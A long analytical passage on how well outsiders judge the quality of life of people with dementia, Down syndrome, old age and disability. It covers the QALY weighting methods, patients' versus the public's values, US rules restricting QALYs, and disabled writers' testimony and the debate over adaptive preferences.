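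What the person is unaware of also matters. Someone who overlooks his memory loss is wrong about his memory, but that gives us little reason to doubt him when he says he enjoyed lunch. On a hedonist theory of well-being, forgetting a loss may even spare him some of its harm, though on an objective-list theory his daughter's lower rating of his quality of life could still be right.

Unawareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in mild dementia. It could explain much of the gap in severe dementia, but there is too little evidence to tell. Many people at that stage can't complete a questionnaire, so the available self-ratings come from those who still can. Engel and colleagues add that carers may have helped some patients to answer. If the carers nudged the answers towards their own opinions, the true disagreement is larger than it appears.

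### A comparison with Down syndrome

Studies of adults with Down syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, partly test this objection. In *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, Ijezie, Healy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies, leaving out people who also had dementia, and found that the adults rated their quality of life higher than proxies did. Failure to notice a decline can't explain this difference, because these adults have had the condition all their lives and have no earlier, more capable self to forget.

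Ijezie and colleagues mention other possible sources of error, including speech difficulties and response biases, such as a tendency to give the answer the interviewer seems to want. The studies also measured quality of life in very different ways, using 51 instruments, only four of which were specific to Down syndrome. The review summarized numerical results in words, so it gives no overall size for the gap.

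However, only seven of the review's 39 studies reported that adults with Down syndrome have a good quality of life, centred on making their own choices and on relationships. Many of the other 32 looked at narrower matters such as exercise or depression, so they didn't necessarily find that these lives were bad. But most of the adults wanted more independence, relationships and a larger part in their communities. Proxies can underrate a person's quality of life even when that person wants a good deal to change.

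### Well-being in old age

Old age has a worse reputation than it deserves. *Emotional Experience Improves With Age* (Carstensen, Turan et al., 2011) notes that younger people persistently see it as a time of sadness and loss. Older people share this view of the typical old person, but most say they are quite satisfied with their own lives.

Carstensen and colleagues tested whether those satisfied answers reflect daily experience. They paged 184 Californians, aged 18 to 94, five times a day for a week. Each time, people rated how strongly they felt 19 emotions, including joy, pride, anger and boredom. The researchers repeated this five and ten years later, adding new people to replace those who had left. As people aged, their emotions became more stable and, on balance, more positive, and they more often felt good and bad emotions at the same time.

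People reported their feelings as they occurred, so fond memories of the past can't explain the improvement. The sample is a bigger problem, because recruiters accepted only people who said their health was at least as good as that of most people their age. In addition, 36 participants died and 13 became incapacitated between one week of paging and the next. The study is therefore good evidence about healthy old age but much weaker evidence about frailty.

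Other evidence suggests that the improvement ends sometime in people's seventies. *The age and well-being “paradox”* (Hansen and Blekesaune, 2022) analysed 15 years of a Norwegian panel of nearly 5,000 people aged 40 to 90, comparing each person only with themselves at other ages. Life satisfaction rose from the early forties, peaked in the mid-seventies, and by 90 was half a standard deviation below its level at 70. Positive feelings held steady until 70 and then fell by 0.8 standard deviations. Worry, fear and other bad feelings became less common until 70 and more common afterwards. Worse health and the loss of partners and friends accounted for part of the decline in life satisfaction and positive feelings.

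Surveys that compare people of different ages at one time can give a more favorable picture of old age. In British figures quoted in *Age-Related Enhancements in Positive Emotionality across The Life Span*, ratings fall after 75, but people over 90 still rate their lives higher than middle-aged people do. This may be partly because happier people live longer. In the pager study, those who felt more positive than negative emotion were more likely to be alive 13 years later, so a survey of 90-year-olds misses many people who were less happy at 60.

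Well-being in old age also depends on where people live. According to *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations*, well-being in rural Malawi falls from age 45 onward, and disability and worsening health account for half of the decline. In richer countries, the gap between old and young has recently widened because young people's mental health has got worse, not because of ageing. Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025), in *The declining mental health of the young*, found that distress used to peak in middle age and now falls steadily with age.

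### Whether having less time left makes people happier

Carstensen explains the improvement with socioemotional selectivity theory, which *Taking time seriously* (1999) sets out. People who expect to live a long time pursue goals that will benefit them later, such as learning and meeting useful contacts, while people who see their time as short prefer what is emotionally rewarding now. A woman who spent her evenings at 30 with strangers who could help her career might spend them at 80 with her oldest friend. This change should make her daily life more pleasant even as her health gets worse.

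The theory predicts that people who feel they have little time left will be happier than others of the same age. Tests have often contradicted this, as Carstensen's own group acknowledges. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) reports that in several studies a shorter time horizon did not improve emotional well-being, and that in some it predicted worse well-being. *Limited Future Time Perspective Is Associated With Lower Emotional Well-Being* (Shavit, Barnes and Carstensen, 2022) reports a survey of 1,101 Americans early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Older people tended to feel better, but at every age those who saw their future as limited felt worse.

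The group has since shifted from studying how much time people think they have to how much they value it. *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring* (Matteson, Chu and Carstensen, 2022), a study of 1,384 adults, found that older people valued their time somewhat more, and that this partly accounted for their greater well-being. But the correlation between age and valuing time was only 0.23, and happy people may value their time because they are enjoying it. Older people in reasonable health often feel better than younger people expect, but there is only weak evidence that a short future is the cause.

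### The last years of life

Well-being is much lower just before death, when it should be highest if a shorter future made people happier. In *Late-Life Decline in Well-Being Across Adulthood*, Gerstorf, Ram and colleagues (2010) took the answers of nearly 11,000 people who had died during three national panel surveys and arranged them by how long each person had left to live. They then fitted two connected straight lines, one for the slow change of earlier years and one for the final phase, and estimated from the data where the lines met.

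| Panel and measure | Final phase begins | Yearly fall before it | Yearly fall during it | Total fall during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, life satisfaction | 4.3 years before death | 0.02 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.56 SD |
| Britain, psychological distress | 4.9 years before death | 0.02 SD | 0.07 SD | 0.32 SD |
| United States, depressive symptoms | 2.9 years before death | 0.03 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.26 SD |

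(SD stands for standard deviations. The last column multiplies the yearly fall by the length of the phase, and all the measures run so that a fall means lower well-being.)

The model fitted the data better than one based on age, and the pattern also appeared among people who died before 70. So the decline seems to be tied more to nearness to death than to age. *Decline in life satisfaction in old age* found a similar turning point, about four years before death, among 414 Berliners who were 70 or older when the study began.

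On the German survey's scale from 0 to 10, the model's average falls from about 6.7 at the start of the final phase to about 5.5 at death, a large drop that still ends slightly above the middle of the scale. The true figure at death is probably lower, because people gave their last interview about two years before they died, on average, and the model extrapolates over the months when many were too ill to take part.

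The rate of decline also varied widely between people. If the rates follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, Gerstorf and colleagues' estimates imply that between 28% and 37% of people in each country did not decline at all in the final phase. *Terminal decline in well being*, a study of 2,910 Germans who had died, found that people with active social lives declined later and less steeply. This doesn't show that company protects people, because healthier people find it easier to stay sociable.

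*Increasing longevity and life satisfaction* (Nemitz, 2021) found that in Germany the decline in well-being before death has grown longer as people live longer. *Historical Changes in Terminal Decline in Well-Being Among Japanese Older Adults* (Nakagawa, Hueluer and colleagues, 2025) compared people in Japan who died between 1987 and 1999 with those who died between 2000 and 2012. The average decline was about the same, but in the later group, people with many diseases had lower life satisfaction, and it fell faster. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that better medicine now keeps people alive through illnesses that would once have killed them sooner.

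None of these studies measured what outsiders expect of a person's last years. An outsider who imagined the average German's last years at 2 out of 10 would still be too pessimistic, while one who expected no decline, having learned that old people are happier than they look, would be too optimistic. There is good evidence that people's lives are better than outsiders expect in mild and moderate dementia, and fairly good evidence for healthy old age in rich countries. We can't assume the same for the last three to five years of life, or for severe dementia, where few people can still rate their own lives.

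## Health valuation exercises and the policies built on them

Many governments decide which treatments to pay for partly by asking healthy people to imagine being ill. If those people expect dialysis to be much worse than it is, their mistake can affect who gets treated. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead, so ten years at 0.7 count as 7 QALYs. According to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), an average American aged 40 has 40.7 years left to live but only 33.6 QALYs, because few people stay in full health to the end.

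QALYs let an agency compare treatments that do different things. A cancer drug that gives someone two more years at a weight of 0.5 adds 1 QALY. So does a new hip that raises someone's weight from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten years. If the hip is cheaper, an agency that wants the most QALYs for its money will pay for hips first. A different set of weights could reverse that choice, so the source of the weights matters a good deal.

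### How an imagined illness becomes a weight

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a condition, say paraplegia, and asks a woman to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers her a shorter life in full health, and keeps shortening it until she finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, she would give up three of those ten years to avoid paraplegia, and paraplegia gets a weight of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

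The standard gamble uses a risk of death instead of lost years. The woman can live with paraplegia for certain, or take a treatment that either cures her or kills her at once. The interviewer varies the risk of death until she can't choose between them. If we call the risk at that point *p*, and count full health as 1 and death as 0, the treatment is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

She thinks life with paraplegia is exactly as good as the treatment, so its weight is also 1 − *p*. If she would accept a risk of death of up to 30%, the weight is 0.7.

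The same woman may weight paraplegia differently in a standard gamble and a time trade-off. If gambling with her life frightens her, she may refuse any risk of death above 5%, which gives paraplegia a weight of 0.95 even though she dreads it. If she cares little about her life ten years from now, she will readily give up the last few years, and the time trade-off will make paraplegia look worse than she thinks it is. *Do we agree on health state outcomes?* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that the time trade-off and other methods differ little on average, though the differences vary a lot between studies.

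Some researchers use a simpler method, the visual analogue scale, on which people mark a point between the worst and the best health they can imagine. They give up nothing by marking a low point. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* gives this as a reason to prefer the time trade-off, since decisions about scarce resources also involve giving something up.

Researchers can't interview the public about every illness, so they mostly ask about combinations of problems from the EuroQol questionnaire (EQ-5D). It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the older version, each has three levels, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. Members of the public value a few states each, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate a weight for every state from their answers.

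A patient then only has to tick boxes describing her health problems. The model uses the public's opinion to score how much those problems lower her quality of life, and nobody asks her whether she minds them.

### Why agencies ask the public

According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, the British and Dutch agencies that assess new treatments use the public's values, while the Swedish one prefers patients'. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* reports that the EuroQol Group, which developed the EQ-5D questionnaire, wants a representative sample of taxpayers to set the values because they fund health services, while the Swedish agency argues that people with a condition know it best and that the values should reflect how well they have adapted.

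*Whom should we ask?* reviewed 82 articles and sorted their arguments into 16 themes in favor of using patients' values and 19 in favor of using the public's. The taxpayer argument is about who has the right to set priorities, while the Swedish agency's is about who knows the facts. Taxpayers may well be entitled to decide how much to spend on preventing blindness, but that doesn't make them right about what it is like to be blind.

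Asking patients also has a practical problem. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that a typical patient study is small and covers people with similar problems, so it can't supply weights for all 243 states. Researchers can get around this by asking a large, mixed sample of the population to value their own current health. This is still a survey of the public, but everyone in it rates a health state they are living in.

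### How far the two sets of values differ

Peeters and Stiggelbout's 2010 meta-analysis (a chapter of Peeters's *Mind the gap*, 2011) pooled 30 studies in which both patients and other people valued health states. Patients gave values about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The table shows the differences on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Comparisons | Patients' values minus other people's |
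|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valuing a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (could be chance) |

A difference of 0.05 is surprisingly small, given how badly outsiders misjudge the moods of dialysis patients. This is probably because most of the studies asked patients to value a written description, such as "some problems with walking about", and patients seem to read such a description much as everyone else does. When patients valued their own health, the gap was about twelve times as large. The standard gamble may show no gap because almost everyone, ill or healthy, is reluctant to risk death, which pushes all the values towards the top of the scale.

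The 0.24 figure matters most for whether outsiders undervalue disabled lives, but it is also the least certain. It comes from only three studies, and the difference between own-health and description studies was no longer statistically significant after Peeters corrected for the number of tests. Some patients may also have had a milder form of the condition than the one the other group read about. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes an earlier review that found a similar difference. Patients and the public gave almost identical values for imagined states, but patients gave higher values when they rated their own. But patients' time trade-off values in that review were lower than the public's.

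Newer work hasn't produced a single reliable figure for the gap. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the difference comes from how researchers measure values, and expected it to shrink with better methods. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* reports that the gap varies in size and direction, and differs between mental and physical health. Peeters and Stiggelbout left out studies of mental health states, so their averages can't show that difference between mental and physical health.

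According to the Swedish study, values from people's own experience tend to be higher overall and seem to give more importance to mental problems than to physical ones. A health system that switched to such values would therefore probably treat difficulty walking as less of a loss and depression as relatively more of one.

### The same disability at two weights

Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6, and people who have it give it 0.8. An agency is considering two drugs. The first would keep someone with the condition alive for ten more years. The second would cure someone with the condition who would live another ten years anyway.

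| What ten years of benefit count as | Public's weight (0.6) | Patients' weight (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a person with the condition alive | 6 QALYs | 8 QALYs |
| Curing a person with the condition | 4 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Keeping a person in full health alive | 10 QALYs | 10 QALYs |

Patients' values strengthen the case for saving disabled people's lives but weaken the case for treating their disabilities. Suppose the life-saving drug and the cure each cost $240,000. Switching from the public's weight to the patients' lowers the life-saving drug's cost per QALY from $40,000 to $30,000 and raises the cure's from $60,000 to $120,000. An agency that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would buy both drugs if it used the public's weight, but only the life-saving drug if it used the patients'.

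No choice of weight avoids this. The first two rows of the table always add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If people with the condition were content enough to give it a weight of 1, saving their lives would count in full, but curing them would count as no benefit.

The table also helps distinguish two complaints about QALYs that people often confuse. One is that the public's 0.6 is a mistake, which better information could correct. The other is that a disabled person's life should not count for less than anyone else's. Using the patients' own weight doesn't resolve the second complaint, because 8 QALYs is still less than 10. Even if every outsider judged disabled lives perfectly, QALYs would give priority to saving people in full health.

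### Whether to trust predictions or feelings

Loewenstein and Ubel argue that finding out how people with the condition feel isn't enough to choose between 0.6 and 0.8. They distinguish decision utility, which is what people choose or say they would give up, from experience utility, which is how they feel from moment to moment. A time trade-off measures decision utility, and the handheld computers in the dialysis study measured experience utility.

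Loewenstein and Ubel accept that decision utility is unreliable because people predict their feelings badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had proposed basing public policy on experience utility instead. Loewenstein and Ubel object that a government that did so might treat an increase in paraplegia as almost harmless, since people adapt to it. They also note that patients don't regard their conditions as harmless. Their group asked colostomy patients to imagine having ten years left and found that the median patient would give up 18 of the 120 months to have normal bowel function, which implies a weight of 0.85. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years. Yet both groups had moods close to healthy people's.

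Loewenstein and Ubel argue that these patients want things that a record of their moods leaves out. Kidney failure rules out many activities, and people may care about having those options even if they are cheerful without them. They may also care about meaning, or about how their lives end. In one experiment, people considered patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care, then said how much healthy life they would give up for better care in that month, such as less pain or more support for the family. Three-quarters would give up some time in at least one scenario, and the median for a single improvement was more than seven months. Someone who cared only about the sum of their good and bad moments should not give up seven healthy months to improve one bad month. But the answer is so extreme that it could equally show that people handle such trade-offs badly.

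A defender of experience utility could reply that the colostomy patients are also making a forecasting error. Dialysis patients overestimated how happy good health would make them, and if colostomy patients do the same, they would be giving up 18 months of life for happiness they wouldn't get. Loewenstein and Ubel's best evidence against this is their adaptation exercise, which did not make people less willing to sacrifice years of life to avoid a disability. But those people were healthy, so the result doesn't rule out the error in patients.

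Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policy needs both kinds of measure. For decisions about a person's own treatment, they would let patients decide on whatever basis they like after telling them how people living with each outcome feel. For public spending, they suggest that a random sample of citizens hear experts explain the research on people's moods and then have plenty of time to deliberate together.

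Informing people is harder than it sounds. Ubel's group offered people two imaginary operations for colon cancer, both of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people said they would rather have any of the complications than die, but most still chose the operation with more deaths. The researchers tried several ways to correct this, with little success. If people hold on to such a simple mistake, a few days on a citizens' panel may not correct their picture of paraplegia either. A randomly chosen panel would also consist mostly of outsiders, unless the organizers invited people with the conditions under discussion.

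### Oregon, the pandemic and the case against QALYs

In the early 1990s, Oregon tried to extend Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked treatments by priority, based partly on a telephone survey in which about a thousand residents rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, objecting that the ranking drew on outsiders' low ratings of life with a disability and so might violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, and the government approved a revised plan in 1993.

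Oregon came close to acting on outsiders' errors, but the disputed version of its treatment list never took effect, so nobody lost treatment because of it. The commissioners had also moved many treatments up or down the list by hand, which makes it hard to tell how much the public's ratings influenced the result.

More recently, states and hospitals wrote plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that many of these plans discriminated against disabled and older people. Some excluded patients with certain disabilities, and others took into account how long a patient was likely to live after recovering or how much care they would need. HHS worked with several states to revise their plans.

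These rules didn't all make the same mistake. A hospital that gives its last ventilator to the patient expected to live longer may not be judging how good those extra years would be. Excluding everyone with a particular disability is closer to the outsiders' error, especially if the disability has little effect on the chance of surviving the virus. But leaving the choice to individual doctors would not obviously be safer, since most American doctors think disabled people have a worse quality of life.

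In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the president and Congress, argued against QALYs in general, saying that insurers use them to cut costs and that they put a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic conditions. It saw this as part of a long history of doctors, legislators and health economists devaluing disabled lives. The claim about life-extending treatments is correct, as the first row of the table shows. But the argument leaves out the effect in the second row, where a low weight makes treating a condition more valuable.

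### The defence of QALYs

Health economists who defend QALYs start from the fact that no health system can pay for everything. If officials don't compare treatments openly, they will still refuse some of them, and patients will find it harder to see why. Loewenstein and Ubel similarly argue that without some measure of welfare, these decisions fall to a political process whose problems are probably worse.

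In a comment from Patients For Affordable Drugs (2023), a man with an incurable blood cancer wrote that the three main drugs keeping him alive had a list price of more than $960,000 a year. He said he couldn't tell whether that was fair, because the United States has no process for working out what a drug is worth. He also acknowledged that disabled people have serious concerns about the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

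A second defence of QALYs is that they often help disabled people. If an agency counted only years of life, a treatment that relieved pain or restored movement without extending life would be worth nothing. HHS accepted this in its rule on the subject, and so refused requests to ban measures that value gains in quality of life. But it rejected the argument that the higher value QALYs give to such treatments makes up for the lower value they give to extending disabled people's lives.

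Disabled people as a group may well get more health from a system that uses QALYs than from one that counts only years of life. But the QALY system disadvantages someone who has an incurable condition and needs a drug to stay alive. It assigns less value to extending her life because of her condition, and she can't benefit from the value it assigns to cures.

Another commenter told HHS that the time trade-off exercises behind the weights are a bigger problem than QALYs themselves, but opposed a rule counting only patients' values because it might undervalue treatments. The commenter is right about the outsiders' error, which enters through the weights, but doesn't answer the objection that any weight below 1 treats disabled lives unequally.

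### What American law allows

American law restricts QALYs but does not ban them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. The provision, quoted in a letter signed by the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), also covers any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a comparable restriction for Medicare's drug price negotiations.

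In 2024 HHS extended the principle to organizations that receive its funding, including state Medicaid agencies. *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) bars these organizations from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people equal access to a benefit or service. In the worked example, a Medicaid agency may not count ten years of a disabled person's life as six or eight when it decides whether to cover a drug, but it may still count the benefit of a cure.

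HHS said researchers may still use QALYs under the rule. If a study lists several possible prices for a drug, a Medicaid agency may negotiate using those calculated without discounting life extension, but using the others could violate the rule. HHS took no position on whether weights should come from patients or the public. A separate section of the regulation bars hospitals and other funded bodies from denying treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value or isn't worth living. HHS said the law also covers discrimination through algorithms and artificial intelligence.

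These provisions survived a lawsuit in 2026. Texas and other states had asked a federal court to strike down the whole 2024 rule, but in September they and the government agreed on a narrower outcome. The *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists the provisions that the court should remove, all of which concern providing services in the community rather than in institutions. The list omits the sections on QALYs and on medical treatment. The court granted the motion on September 23, according to LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026). HHS has said it plans to reconsider parts of the rule, so the sections on QALYs and medical treatment may still change.

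A bill before the House of Representatives, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would go further and prohibit QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions throughout federal health programs. The advocacy group PIPC (2025) supports it as a way to carry out a recommendation of the National Council on Disability. As of June 2026, a year after its introduction, the bill had not advanced, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

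HHS itself still uses QALYs to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations, such as safety rules. For 2026, Kearsley gives a central value of $726,000 per QALY when future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, and $1,205,000 at 7%. These figures don't determine whether a particular patient gets a drug, which is the use the law restricts.

### Counting every added year equally

In a 2022 brief, the National Council on Disability described several alternatives to the standard QALY. One of them, the equal value of life years gained, removes the conflict between saving disabled lives and treating disability. It counts each added year of life the same for every patient and counts gains in quality of life as QALYs do. In the worked example, ten more years would count as 10 whether or not the person had the condition, and the cure would still count as 4 using the public's weight.

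The consumer group Families USA (2024) asked HHS to state explicitly that agencies may use this method to set fair drug prices. HHS declined to approve any method by name but wrote that a measure that doesn't discount life extension on the basis of disability probably complies with the rule.

Using the method alongside QALYs is more controversial. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), by a disability-rights legal group, argues that ICER's use of the combination breaks the law. ICER is an American institute that evaluates drug prices. The HHS rule partly supports this argument, because a combined measure may be illegal if one part discounts the years a treatment adds to disabled people's lives and that part affects the price or the decision.

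Suppose one drug keeps a dying person with the condition alive for ten years, and another does the same and also cures the condition. Equal value for added years would score both drugs at 10, although nearly anyone would prefer the second. Health years in total, another method in the council's brief, would score the second drug higher because it adds years of life and gains in quality instead of multiplying them. But both methods need a number for how much better life is without the condition, and an agency that takes that number from healthy people's guesses will probably overstate the benefit of a cure.

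## Disabled people's testimony and whether adaptation discredits it

Disabled people have described their lives in essays, speeches and letters as well as in questionnaires. Harriet McBryde Johnson's *Unspeakable Conversations* (2003), one of the best-known essays, recounts her arguments with the philosopher Peter Singer. Johnson, a disability-rights lawyer in South Carolina, had lived with a muscle-wasting disease for more than forty years. Singer thinks the law should let parents kill a newborn with a severe disability, partly so that they can have another child with a better chance of happiness.

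Singer believes no newborn is yet a person with a right to life, so Johnson asked him why parents should be free to kill disabled babies but not others. He answered partly that parents, including adoptive parents, prefer healthy babies. She replied that mixed-race babies could be just as hard to place for adoption. Singer agreed that killing them for that reason would be horrible, but he thought preferences about disability, unlike those about race, were reasonable because disability makes a person "worse off".

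Singer's case for treating disabled babies differently therefore depended on a claim about well-being, which Johnson denied: "I don't think so. Not in any meaningful sense." He then asked her to picture a disabled child on a beach, watching the other children play. Johnson, who had been such a child, wrote back about how she had enjoyed herself on the beach without standing, walking or running, and how much it had annoyed her when people felt sorry for her.

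Her answer is a childhood memory several decades old, and it doesn't show how most disabled children feel. But it is better evidence than an imaginary scene, which is all Singer had offered.

### What the testimony contains

Much of this testimony is about what people do and whom they do it with. Johnson practised law, helped get a bill through the state legislature, and loved speeding through the streets of Charleston in her power wheelchair. Every morning an assistant moved her limbs, bathed and dressed her, and helped her braid her hair.

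*Disability and Well-Being* quotes a similar description that Connie Panzarino wrote in 1990. She was mostly paralysed, could swallow only puréed food, and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a private psychotherapy and art therapy practice, owned her home and a van, served on several boards, had a lover, petted her cat with her chin, and took her blender when she went out to dinner with friends.

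Other people could have checked nearly everything on Panzarino's list, even though a sceptic might doubt that she was as content as she sounds. Objective-list theorists think work, friendship and love make a life go well, so on their theory the list is direct evidence of her well-being. But the list is selective. People can choose the details that make their lives look good, and those who publish essays probably have more education and support than most disabled people.

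Other disabled people write that their conditions have made their lives worse. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) cites two of them. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, who has depression and osteoarthritis, wrote that his disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all stigma disappeared. Ellen Painter Dollar has a disorder that makes bones break easily, sometimes when a child is only dancing in her living room. She hates the disorder but not her life, and she thinks living with the disorder can bring wisdom and love. Hiller finds it hard to see decades of chronic migraines as a "mere difference".

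These three writers all have conditions that involve pain or depression, whereas Johnson wrote that she had been entirely comfortable in her body since her spine settled into its own shape. This difference fits the finding that people in pain rate life with pain lower than outsiders do, although four writers are too few to establish a pattern.

One person can also give both kinds of testimony. Matthew Cavedon, an attorney who has never been able to stand, writes in Compact that he has had an extremely happy life, but that his infant daughter will be able to escape him as soon as she can climb a stair or two.

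### What people can know about lives they haven't lived

Marsh separates three claims that disabled people make. The first is that they are happy and value being disabled. The second is that their disability does not make them worse off, or would not in a just society. The third and most general is that physically disabled people as a group are no worse off than others.

A deaf woman knows better than any hearing stranger whether she enjoys her life and likes being deaf. But if she has never heard anything, her experience can't tell her whether she would have been happier with hearing. Marsh compares this to his own life. He feels sure he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but he doesn't think he knows it. A hearing man who feels sure he would be less happy deaf has the same problem, so outsiders are no better placed to make the comparison.

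When Johnson told Singer that "we" are not worse off, she was speaking for disabled people in general. Her own life is poor evidence for that, and the panel studies, which are better evidence, mostly contradict it. But they don't contradict what she wrote about herself. If disabled people's life satisfaction were half a standard deviation lower on average, and both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, about 31% of disabled people would still be more satisfied than the average non-disabled person.

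People who become disabled as adults are in a better position to compare, because they have lived both ways. But they still have to rely on memory, as Brickman's accident victims did when they rated their past happiness.

### The fox and the grapes

*Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience* (Stramondo, 2023) discusses what other bioethicists have called the "Paradox of Experience". Living with a condition is an asset in debates about it, because it gives people knowledge that others can't easily get, but it also seems to be a liability, because it might distort their judgment.

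The usual reason for calling it a liability comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who in 1983 borrowed Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach some grapes it wants, so it decides they must be sour. Nobody should rely on the fox's opinion, because it would have decided the same thing however sweet the grapes were. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. As Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Elster thinks the trouble is that the fox fools itself. On his account, if it had knowingly taught itself to like a sweeter fruit on a lower branch, its new preference would have been rational.

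The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who make the best of terrible conditions. His examples were a hopeless beggar, a dominated housewife and a hardened unemployed person, who take pleasure in small mercies because they have to keep going. A government that looked only at satisfaction might conclude that such people needed nothing. Begon points out that these people aren't much like the fox, since many of them know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it.

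The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Elster's test is too broad. Many adults have dropped a childhood ambition without noticing why, and we don't usually think they are mistaken about the careers they have now. Nussbaum looks at what people prefer instead of how they came to prefer it. On her account, a preference is adaptive if a lack of options has led someone to prefer what is worse for them.

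The bioethicist Dan Brock applied a related worry to disability in 2005. He accepted that disabled people may do well on subjective measures, partly because they adapt, but argued that serious disabilities still keep them from some valuable activities and experiences and leave them less able to direct their own lives. This objection doesn't require disabled people to be wrong about how they feel.

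Many contented patients, unlike the fox, still want what they lost, so sour grapes can't explain their good moods. Colostomy patients, for example, are in nearly as good a mood as healthy people but would still give up months of life to be rid of the colostomy. The fable better fits the disabled people who, as Begon mentions, would turn down a cure.

### Four ways of adapting

"Adaptation" covers several different changes, and the theories of well-being disagree about which of them make a life better.

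| Change | Example | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New skills | A blind man learns to cook by touch | Gain if he enjoys it | Gain if he wants to cook | Gain |
| New goals | An injured runner takes up painting | Gain if she enjoys it | Gain if her new desires come true | Gain if painting is worthwhile |
| Lower standards | A man starts comparing himself with sicker patients | Gain if he feels better | No gain unless his desires change too | No gain beyond any extra happiness |
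| Dulled feeling | A woman stops noticing an ache | Gain, unless her pleasures fade too | Gain if she wanted the ache to stop | No gain beyond the relief |

Brock's objection is strong when people adapt through lower standards or dulled feeling, which can make them more satisfied without giving them anything else of value. It is weak when they adapt by learning new skills, because the man who has learned to cook by touch can cook again. New goals are the hardest case, because painting may be as worthwhile as running, but a person could also satisfy more of her desires just by wanting less. Some desire theorists try to avoid this problem by counting only the desires people would have under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed.

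A single rating of life satisfaction can't show which of these changes has happened, but ratings of separate parts of life give a clue. The disabled men in Pagán-Rodríguez's German study regained their satisfaction with leisure but not with health. If they had simply lowered all their standards, both should have recovered. Some of them may have found new ways to spend their time. (His loose definition of disability makes this weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.)

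### Replies to the objection

Barnes, who defends the Mere Difference View, argues in *Precis of The Minority Body* that outsiders are not justified in dismissing most positive testimony about disability as adaptive preference. Her main objection is that the dismissal is circular. On Nussbaum's definition, we can call a woman's preference for her disabled life adaptive only if we already know that this life is worse for her, but her testimony was supposed to help us find out whether it is.

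The colleague who congratulated Ubel on showing how deeply his patients were in denial made this mistake. If good ratings count as a symptom of denial, no rating could show that a patient's life is good. In *Disability, Ideology, and Quality of Life* (2005), Amundson accused biomedical ethics of bias and called the common assumption that disability is typically bad for people the "Standard View". In *‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’* (2008), Goering recommended that bioethicists begin with a presumption in favor of believing disabled people.

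The charge of circularity works against Nussbaum's definition but not against Elster's, which depends on how a preference formed and not on whether its object is bad. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither kind of account supports a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments. That seems right, because to apply Elster's test we would have to know how a particular person's preference formed, and we can't learn that from their diagnosis or their use of a wheelchair.

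Brock can also avoid the charge of circularity by naming the goods that a person lacks. He would then have to show that she lacks them, which would be hard to do for work, love or friendship in Panzarino's case.

A second reply is that people don't apply the same test to anyone else. *Disability and Well-Being* argues that the criteria for adaptive preferences should be the same for disability as for moving to another country, changing one's marital status or having a child. New parents give up hobbies, see less of their friends and come to regard five hours' sleep as a good night. When they say they are happy, hardly anyone dismisses it as mere adaptation.

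One difference is that parents and migrants usually choose their new lives, whereas the fox has no choice about going without grapes. Refugees, or couples who wanted children and couldn't have them, are a closer comparison. But we don't normally assume they are deluded either if they say years later that their lives are good.

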